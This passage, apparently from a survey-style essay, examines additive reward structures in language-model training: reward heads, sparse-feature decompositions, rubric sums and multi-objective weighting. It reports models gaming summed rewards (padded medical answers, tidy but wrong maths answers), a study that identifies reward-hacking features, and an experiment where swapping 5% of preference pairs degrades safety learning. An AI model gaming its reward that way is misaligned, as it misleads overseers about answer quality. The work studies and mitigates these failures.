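The designer also has to think of the right product. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a method from 2010 that searches for such combinations by joining simple features with a logical AND, though it needs hand-made features with integer values. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of polynomials, which includes products, and select the useful ones automatically. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests training a neural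 network to predict the reward and using the activations of its second-to-last layer as features.

### The last step of a reward model

The reward models that developers use for language models already have this form. To make one, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that scores possible next words with a single row of weights, the reward head. The reward is

r = w · h + b,

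where h is the activation after the last layer, at the final position of the text.

The additive last step restricts such a model very little, because the layers below it can compute products, thresholds and anything else the reward depends on. Using a linear head therefore doesn't assume that human preferences are additive. But the 4,096 numbers in h have no names, unlike "fast" and "pedestrians", so the weights alone explain almost nothing.

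One way around this is to split the reward by component. The residual stream is a running sum, so h equals the initial vector e plus the output of every attention and MLP block. Taking the dot product of w with each part gives

r = w · e + Σ (w · attention output) + Σ (w · MLP output) + b.

A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks, and each gets one number. The final normalisation step complicates the split because it rescales h by its overall size, which depends on every component. The split is exact for a given input if the rescaling factor is held fixed at its value for that input.

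### Why an exact sum is not a list of causes

Each term measures only what a component writes directly in the direction the head reads, not how later components use that output. Suppose an early component detects that an answer is polite and writes this in a direction the head does not read. A late component reads the signal and adds 5 to the reward. A backup would add the same 5 if the late component's output were missing.

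| Component | Term in the sum | Drop in reward after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 5 |
| Late | 5 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

The terms add up exactly to the reward of 5, but removing the component whose term is 5 doesn't change the reward, which depends entirely on a component whose term is 0. A developer who relied on these terms to stop the model from rewarding politeness would start with the wrong component.

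### The reward-lens measurements

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) looked for this kind of disagreement in two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, both versions of Llama with about 8 billion parameters. For about 695 pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, Nadaf calculated how much each component's term contributed to the difference in reward. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of the pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

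Nadaf then used activation patching, replacing each component's activations on the better answer with those from the worse one, and ranked the 64 components by the size of the change in reward. The table gives the rank correlation between a component's share of the sum and its patching effect:

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
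| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These numbers would be close to 1 if the terms were a good guide to causes. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest terms came from the last three MLPs (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching these MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects were all in the first two layers, and the first MLP had the largest, at 30.31.

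The evidence is much more limited than the number of pairs suggests. Each correlation in the table comes from a single pair of answers, so the averages of −0.256 and −0.027 rest on three pairs per model. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, and at that speed 695 pairs would have taken two weeks of GPU time per model. Nadaf acknowledges the limitation but considers the result robust because it recurs in six cases, although all six come from one author's study of two closely related models.

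Nadaf's explanation is that other paths can compensate for a missing late MLP but not for a damaged early layer. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the normalisation step and the head come after it. No later layer can compensate for its absence, so its patching effect should be close to its term.

More likely, the two measurements cover different parts of the text. The terms describe only the final position, where the head reads the activation. The patch copies activations position by position until the shorter text runs out. If the worse answer is shorter, the patch never reaches the final position of the better one, and changing the last MLP's output anywhere else can't affect the reward. Patching the first layer, by contrast, scrambles most of the text that later layers read. Its effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average reward difference of 6.4 between helpful and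 less helpful answers, so it looks more like damage than like a good answer becoming slightly worse.

ArmoRM scores an answer on 19 objectives, and a separate network sets their weights for each prompt, so no single w describes the weights. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions for both measurements, so the ArmoRM correlations concern a quantity that differs from the model's actual reward.

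The argument that an exact sum isn't a list of causes is sound without these measurements, but the measurements don't show how large the gap is in practice. A fairer test would patch only the final position, on a few hundred pairs, for Skywork or another model with a single reward direction. The last MLP would serve as a check, because the two rankings have to agree there.

Nadaf also tested directions for concepts such as agreement and verbosity. Adding more of the agreement direction to Skywork's activation raised the reward linearly. This is weak evidence for additivity, because by default the library adds the direction after the final layer, where a linear head would produce a nearly straight line for almost any direction. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the concept's alignment with w, much as r = w · h + b predicts.

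### Rewards made of sparse features

The reward can also be split by the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of by component. If the SAE rewrites h as b′ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., then the reward is approximately

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + ... + constant.

Applying a linear reward head to an SAE's reconstruction of h combines two additive steps. Each feature has a fixed coefficient, w · d, and adds that coefficient times its strength to the reward. A feature with a coefficient of 0.5 and a strength of 4 adds 2. The approximation misses whatever part of h the SAE fails to reconstruct, and even a small error matters if it points along w.

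Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid that error with a design they call SARM. They cut a Llama model in half, pass the activation at the midpoint through an SAE's encoder, and attach the reward head directly to the feature strengths:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... .

The sum is exact because there is no decoder, and so nothing to reconstruct. In the largest version, 192 of 65,536 features are active for each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the SAE only on the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that represent whole statements instead of single words.

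The readable design didn't make the model less accurate. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out good answers, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an untrained layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, and training the SAE on every token lowered it to 71.5. These results are good evidence that a reward can be additive in learned features without losing accuracy, though, as with any linear reward head, not that the qualities people value are additive.

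GPT-4o labelled the features from texts that activate them, and many of the weights look sensible. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. But a label can make a feature sound better than its examples justify. The examples for a positively weighted feature called "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions. A developer who read only the label would think the model rewards ethics, when part of that reward may be for polite endings.

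### What changing a weight can show

To test whether they could control the model, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for good answers to safety-related prompts and hardly changed for everything else.

Much of this follows from the formula. Multiplying w by c changes the reward by (c − 1) × w × z, so every answer on which the feature is inactive keeps its old score. The experiment also shows that the feature is active mostly on safe answers, which is useful to a developer who wants to adjust the model. Because no computation follows the sum, interactions between features can't alter the effect of the adjustment.

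The experiment doesn't show why the feature is active. A feature that detected the words "I'm sorry" would also be active often in safe answers and rarely elsewhere, so it would pass the same test. The model would then give a high reward to an answer that apologised and went on to explain how to build a weapon. To rule this out, a developer could change the content of the answers while keeping the apology, then change the apology while keeping the content, and measure the feature's strength each time.

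### Changing the training data

*SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to study two ordinary reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. The SAE reads the activation three quarters of the way through the network. The remaining layers lie between the features and the reward head, so, unlike in SARM, the features have no exact weights in the reward.

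Li and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They scored each training pair by adding up the differences in these features, counting features of unsafe answers as negative. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models from the altered data. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety and on ordinary chat after swapping 5% of the pairs:

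| Pairs chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By largest difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping 0.5% of the pairs, or about 500, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1 when the pairs were selected using the features. The larger model showed the same pattern. An additive score over 32 features can therefore identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety, which would help an attacker as much as an auditor.

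Cleaning the data helped less. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 in the small model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the large one. Removing random pairs instead gave 93.0 and 94.3. Gains of one or two points are hard to separate from chance here, since even swapping a random 0.5% of the pairs raised the small model's safety accuracy by almost a point.

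Retraining is an intervention, but on the data, and Li and colleagues used the features only to select which data to change. The result shows that pairs with a high score matter for safety, but not that the reward model uses these 32 features when it scores an answer. A simple text classifier that detects refusals might have picked out many of the same pairs. Li and colleagues leave the question of whether the model uses the features to future work on changing them directly.

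### Retraining a language model on a repaired reward

The most direct test is to remove some features from the reward and see what a language model learns from the rest. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without giving better answers, for example by padding them.

They first used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a new reward network that could distinguish a language model's answers after training from its answers before. When they knew the original reward, the new one's rank correlation with it averaged 0.87. They then split the new reward into feature terms with an SAE, which they trained with an extra penalty for errors along w. They flagged every feature that contributed much more to the reward on a set of known hacked answers than it usually did.

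Because the reward is a sum, deleting the flagged terms is simple. Beigi and colleagues retrained the language model on the remaining terms, and in another version they also penalised the flagged ones:

| | Original reward | Flagged terms removed | Flagged terms penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward minus true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
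| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

This is much better evidence about causes than changing a weight and recomputing the score, because the language model's behaviour changed, which the formula did not guarantee. Removing an equal number of unflagged features would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the flagged ones.

Giving each feature a fixed weight could still cause problems. Five of the 22 features flagged for excessive length concerned unnecessary caveats. If the same features respond to a necessary warning about a drug, deleting their terms also removes the reward for that warning. In the last row of the table, the model became less cautious with harmless requests without becoming more willing to help with harmful ones, which is reassuring about a similar risk. Beigi and colleagues also need roughly 100 to 500 examples of a hack before they can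 flag its features, so the method can't find hacks that nobody has noticed yet.

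## Adding up criteria: a medical rubric and a mathematics reward

The weights in a linear reward head are hard to interpret because nobody chose what its inputs measure. Rubric rewards avoid this problem. A person or a language model writes a checklist of what a good answer should do. A separate language model, the judge, checks an answer against each criterion, and its verdicts become the reward. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

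Most developers combine the verdicts with a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights).

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. Criteria that describe behaviour to avoid have negative weights.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from its medical training data. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria with weights that total 233. Listing concrete warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, earns 8. An answer that omits the warning signs can therefore recover most of the lost points by repeating what the user said. This is called compensation, and every weighted sum allows it.

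A criterion's actual influence can also differ from its assigned weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give graded scores instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion typically raises the judge's score by 20 and meeting another raises it by 5, the first counts four times as much under equal weights. Rescaling the scores to remove this imbalance made the rankings worse, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria on which the judge was unsure. With one judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. But Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their test assumes additivity.

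### What one more criterion is worth

Suppose a medical rubric has three criteria: correctly judging how urgent the case is, mentioning rest, and mentioning fluids. A model meets the first with probability 0.3 and each of the other two with probability 0.9, all independently. An equal-weight sum gives an expected reward of (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7. Under conjunctive aggregation, where the answer earns 1 if it meets all three criteria and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243.

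The table shows how fast the expected reward rises as each probability rises:

| | Judging urgency | Mentioning rest, or fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three must hold | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

When the criteria are summed, a small improvement on any of them is worth the same, so training favours whichever is easiest to improve. The easy criteria here have little room left for improvement, but a real rubric may have dozens of easy criteria. When all three criteria must hold, a small improvement on the hard one is worth three times as much as the same improvement on either easy one.

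The conjunction, however, gives almost no useful feedback to a model that rarely meets the criteria. If the model meets each criterion with probability 0.1, improving any of them is worth only 0.01.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how summing rubric criteria affects training, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trained on medical prompts with rubrics. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

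They then measured the model in two ways on HealthBench, a public medical benchmark. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The 4B model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case.

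The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and had the training judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Checks like this take little effort, and any developer who uses a rubric could run them.

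### Changing how the criteria combine

The researchers next sorted each prompt's criteria into two to five groups without changing a word. A group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and its weight is the total weight of its members. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. They tried several other variants too:

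| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of single criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same wording, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. This is good evidence that the harm came partly from how the criteria were combined. Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well as a strict AND, so the result doesn't favor a strict AND in particular.

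Grouping also makes the judge read several criteria together and return one verdict for all of them, and some of the gain may come from reading them together. To measure the effect of the arithmetic alone, one could have the judge score each criterion separately, as before, and multiply the verdicts within each group.

The edited answers suggest that grouping helped mainly by removing the reward for padding, and much less by increasing the reward for key advice. With groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward (the change was −0.3 instead of +7.3), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. The formula for conjunctions predicts this when the rest of the group usually fails.

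### Length, judge and data

Answer length seems to explain little of the sum-trained model's low appropriateness score. Halving the response limit made its answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. Adjusting the weights didn't help either. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, appropriateness was 25.3.

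At its strongest setting, a penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but mostly by limiting how much the model learned. Coverage at that setting rose only to 28.4.

The training data don't seem to be the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, so in medicine it beat every rubric reward. But it lowered the 8B model's score on a graduate-level science test by 12 points, while the plain sum and ProRubric each raised it by about 7.

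All of these scores come from AI judges. The main one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another on a separate labelled set (0.62 against 0.65), but it did noticeably worse on complex answers (0.45 against 0.57). GPT-5.6-luna, from a different company, ranked the models in nearly the same order. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the measured loss of appropriateness was much smaller, at 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

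Another experiment complicates the case against addition. The researchers kept the sum but added a criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, and coverage didn't suffer. They don't include this criterion in their method because it closely resembles the physicians' test. But a developer could have thought of it without seeing the test, much as the designer of a driving reward could add a term for speeding near pedestrians. Earlier researchers blamed the same kind of failure on rubrics that leave out important faults, and this result supports them. Both explanations seem to be partly right, since ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1, higher than with either change alone.

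That is still 11 points below the untrained model. ProRubric adds up its groups, so success in one can compensate for failure in another, and extra material can earn points. Its answers average 9,800 characters. Part of the untrained model's high score comes from cautious answers that miss most of the detailed criteria, so appropriateness alone doesn't settle which model is better. Blind comparisons don't settle it either. Among medical pairs with a clear winner, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model over ProRubric 80% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so only 33% of the time.

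### Results outside medicine

The researchers repeated the training in three other domains and scored answers on four general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and adapting to the user's situation. The table gives the change from the untrained model:

| | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

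Training on the sum made the model considerably better at writing. The losses outside medicine are much smaller, and the 7.1-point loss in dialogue may not be a real deterioration. Both blind judges preferred the sum-trained model's dialogue answers to the untrained model's, and most of the loss came from the criterion on repetition.

The edits partly explain the pattern. In medicine, naming an item raised the score 32% as much as adding real substance did, and in dialogue 13% as much. It produced no detectable gain in science or writing. Science criteria tend to require a derivation, so a passing mention doesn't satisfy them. The summed score still rewarded correct material that nobody had requested.

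In science, ProRubric, which rewrites and groups the criteria, recovered 7.5 points. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting them one by one while still summing the scores did no better. The science rubrics also had about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, and four domains are too few to tell whether the subject or the number of criteria made the difference.

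### A mathematics reward that rose while accuracy fell

A sum of only three criteria can fail too. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, as the model learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were usually wrong.

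Yuan and colleagues call this reward-profile collapse. An answer's profile is its list of scores, so an answer that is wrong but tidy and short has the profile (0, 1, 1). Profiles with equal totals, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), look the same once the scores are summed, and training drifts toward whichever is easiest to produce.

A fully correct answer, with profile (1, 1, 1), scores 3, while a tidy wrong answer scores only 2, and the correct answer ranks higher under any positive weights. In the medical case, the sum gave no credit for leaving out needless material, so an answer could get a perfect score even if it buried its main advice. The mathematics sum ranks the best answer first, but training on it still made the model less accurate.

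### Is the sum at fault, or the climb?

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule that helps here. For a small idealised training step, the change in any one objective is

change ≈ step size × covariance of that objective with the total score,

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model currently gives. Accuracy improves if the correct answers among them tend to have higher totals. A better answer that the model almost never gives hardly affects the covariance, however high its score.

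Suppose 49.5% of a model's answers are correct but long and untidy, with a total of 1. Another 49.5% are wrong but short and tidy, with a total of 2, and the last 1% are good in all three respects, with a total of 3. The covariance of accuracy with the total is about −0.24, so accuracy falls at first. In the idealised update, each step multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

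| | Start | After some training | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy | 51% | 22% | 89% |
| Short, tidy, wrong answers | 50% | 78% | 11% |

The total rises throughout, but accuracy falls by more than half before the rare good answers take over. Real training may never get past the middle column, because it learns only from answers it has sampled. If 1% of answers are good in every respect, a group of eight contains none of them 92% of the time. Whatever makes the other answers shorter may also make the good ones rarer.

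Final scores on three mathematics benchmarks show how much of this applies to the real model. Yuan and colleagues' remedy raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. It still uses a weighted sum at each step, but the weights change during training. They also tried giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of each other reward, and using an older method that favours whichever reward has recently improved.

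| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed weights, double for accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Weights that follow recent improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues' changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights gave worse results on all three criteria than the settings in the next two rows. It therefore failed to find the best equal-weight sum this model could reach, which is a failure of optimisation. A different optimiser, which rescales each reward before adding them with equal weights, reached an accuracy of 52.5 with almost the same average, 74.9.

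The last row also suggests a fault in the objective. That model has the highest accuracy, which most people would want from a mathematics model, but an equal-weight average ranks it below the model that got only 37.5% right. Hard problems need long solutions, which more often hit the length limit before the model can finish in the required format. Until the model becomes more capable, accuracy and tidiness conflict, and an equal-weight sum gives up too much accuracy. So I would blame both the climb and the weights, and blame addition itself less than in the medical case.

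The collapse doesn't always happen. Another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved its accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9 with equal fixed weights and to 18.6 with changing weights. A sum with fixed weights does nearly as well as one with changing weights when its parts don't compete. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 78.9 with fixed weights and 79.5 with changing ones.

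### How often objectives interfere

Lu and Jiang use the term cross-objective interference for cases where one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. They trained three small models on mathematics problems, each with ten ways of combining accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy fell every time. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed equal-weight sum caused interference.

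To check whether unstable training alone explained the fall in accuracy, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward for accuracy only. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they rewarded all three objectives. Accuracy started at 0.02, so the model trained on all three objectives lost part of a large gain.

Several of the ten methods don't use a fixed sum. One of them, Tchebycheff scoring, concentrates on the objective furthest from its ideal value. It still interfered on both Qwen2.5 models, so replacing the sum doesn't guarantee that interference will be avoided. The conciseness reward may be partly responsible, because it went to answers shorter than the average of all earlier training answers, and that average keeps falling as answers shrink. In a summarisation task with the same reward, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

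The covariance rule doesn't explain every decline. In the mathematics runs, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative on individual prompts, yet accuracy still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. The rule describes one small step and can miss effects that build up over hundreds of steps.

Lu and Jiang's remedy raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. At the strongest setting, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By the end, accuracy had 74% of the total weight, but the summaries still collapsed.

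### Trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach

Even perfect training on a weighted sum rules out some compromises. Suppose a model can answer risky medical questions in three styles:

| Style | Helpfulness | Caution | Weighted sum, with weight w on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 0 | w |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Guarded | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

No style beats the balanced one on both counts, so it is a reasonable choice. But either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced style never has the highest sum. If it scored 0.6 on both counts, it would have the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

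The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats on every criterion. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the limit of weighted sums geometrically. Choosing weights is like choosing the angle of a straight line, then sliding it outward until it last touches the set of possible outcomes. The line can touch the parts of the front that bulge outward, but never the bottom of a dent. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) adds that weighted sums depend on the scale of each objective, whereas the Pareto front does not.

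A good reply to this objection is that a model could use the bold style half the time and the guarded style the other half, averaging 0.5 on both counts, which beats the balanced style. If only averages matter, the model loses nothing by missing the balanced style. But every user then gets an answer that fails completely in one respect. *gTLO* (2022) notes that under a non-linear rule, scoring the average outcome generally differs from averaging the scores of individual outcomes. If the score is the lower of the two numbers, the mixture's average outcome scores 0.5, but each of its answers scores 0. The dent therefore matters most when the same answer has to be both helpful and cautious, as a conjunction requires.

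Non-linear rules can reach some of these compromises. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smooth version of Tchebycheff scoring handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps. Changing the weights during training can have a similar effect. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that weights inversely proportional to each objective's margin over a minimum level follow the gradient of the logarithm of the product of those margins. Each step uses a weighted sum, but over many steps training increases the product, in which a very low score on one objective is hard to make up for with the others.

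A correct, tidy and short answer has the highest sum under any positive weights, so none of this is needed to explain the mathematics collapse.

### The case for sums

A summed reward gives a model feedback before it can do everything right. When ProRubric used a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, and GRPO learns nothing from such sets. Fan and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts also produce many ties. With the judge mentioned earlier, graded scores ranked 75.3% of answer groups entirely correctly, compared with 31.4% for yes-or-no verdicts.

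Some criteria do trade off. A literature review may be just as useful if it covers one minor method instead of another. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of a research topic, the 4B model trained on the plain sum scored 62.9 and the ProRubric model scored 61.1.

Additivity also simplifies the mathematics of long tasks. Standard reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of what follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this step is invalid when a non-linear rule combines the objectives. In its example, such a rule led the learner to a policy that was worse on average on every objective than another available policy.

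Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports both the benefits and the dangers of a sum in a small search agent. The reward added the answer's word overlap with the correct answer (its F1 score) to a bonus for using retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the reward had climbed to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then made the other terms depend on correctness:

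reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties),

where σ is an S-shaped curve. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. A wrong answer no longer gains anything by looking well researched, though it also escapes the penalties.

Removing the extra terms was worse than adding them. With F1 alone, the agent flooded the search tool with requests and training collapsed at around step 600. The plain sum gave poorer results but kept training going. Verma suggests that several different signals are unlikely to run out at the same time. These runs come from one practitioner and one kind of agent, but they suggest that summed signals can keep training going even when they define success poorly.

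Other designs still add up the scores but protect only the criteria that nothing should offset. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for the safety of AI agents, gives a whole category a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict rule in it. It then averages the categories, so good scores in other categories can still offset the violation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how the criteria depend on one another to adjust the judge's scores before combining them.

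Such gates work only if the model sometimes passes them. Verma warns that when correct answers are extremely rare, a correctness gate blocks nearly all the other feedback, and recommends fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

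## Combining the preferences of many people

A reward model gives each answer one score, but people disagree about which answers are good, so it has to combine different people's preferences as well as different criteria. A developer could add up utilities, which measure how much each answer is worth to each person, or ask people only which of two answers is better and add up those comparisons. The case for adding utilities is older and more explicit, but reward models mostly learn from comparisons, which people find easier to give.

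### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He measured utility by the gambles a person would accept. If someone is indifferent between a certain outcome and a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 1, the certain outcome is worth 1/2. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, set out his premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
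2. Society also ranks gambles by the expected value of some social utility.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

Harsanyi concluded that social utility must be a constant plus a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society also prefers any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

Two people are enough to show the idea of the proof. Write W(1,0) for the social utility of an outcome worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second. A coin toss between (1,1) and (0,0) gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, and so does a coin toss between (1,0) and (0,1). Both people are indifferent between the two gambles, so by the third premise society is too. By the second premise, society values each gamble at the average of its two outcomes. Setting the averages equal and doubling them gives

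W(1,1) − W(1,0) − W(0,1) + W(0,0) = 0.

This is the formula for an interaction, with people as the parts. The premises therefore rule out any interaction between one person's utility and another's. The general proof applies the same reasoning to every possible gamble.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights. It also doesn't specify how to compare one person's utility with another's, because a person's choices between gambles don't fix the unit of their utility scale. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves every social ranking unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as the same amount of benefit to two people.

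### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, and two people want it equally:

| Policy | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sums are equal, so a society that adds utilities with equal weights has no reason to toss the coin. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

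Harsanyi replied in 1975 that this view has absurd consequences. If tossing a coin is better than giving the good to A, then after A wins the toss it must be better to toss again, so nobody ever gets the good. He also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that already determines people's talents and circumstances.

Epstein and Segal answer that the toss changes the situation. Once B has had a fair chance and lost, the two claims are no longer equal, and there is no reason to toss again. They partly agree with Harsanyi about nature's lottery, since a second lottery may add nothing if people have already had equal chances. They replace his second premise with weaker conditions, including a preference for tossing a coin when two options are equally good for society but people disagree about them. Social utility then has to be quadratic. With two people,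 one example is

0.5 × (u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

which gives 0.5 for the certain award and 0.75 for the toss. The product u₁u₂ is an interaction between the two people. The cost is that society has to keep track of the chances people have already had and adjust their weights accordingly.

I find the answer to the repeated toss convincing, though it doesn't show that fairness requires a coin toss. Either way, the sum leaves out something that many people care about, and better data wouldn't put it back. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a case without chance. One answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the first answer, so here addition itself removes the concern for distribution. The loss is smaller than it may look, because a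 sum of utilities isn't a sum of goods. If a dose of medicine helps a sick person more than a healthy one, the sum already favours giving it to the sick person.

### Adding comparisons along a chain

Reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

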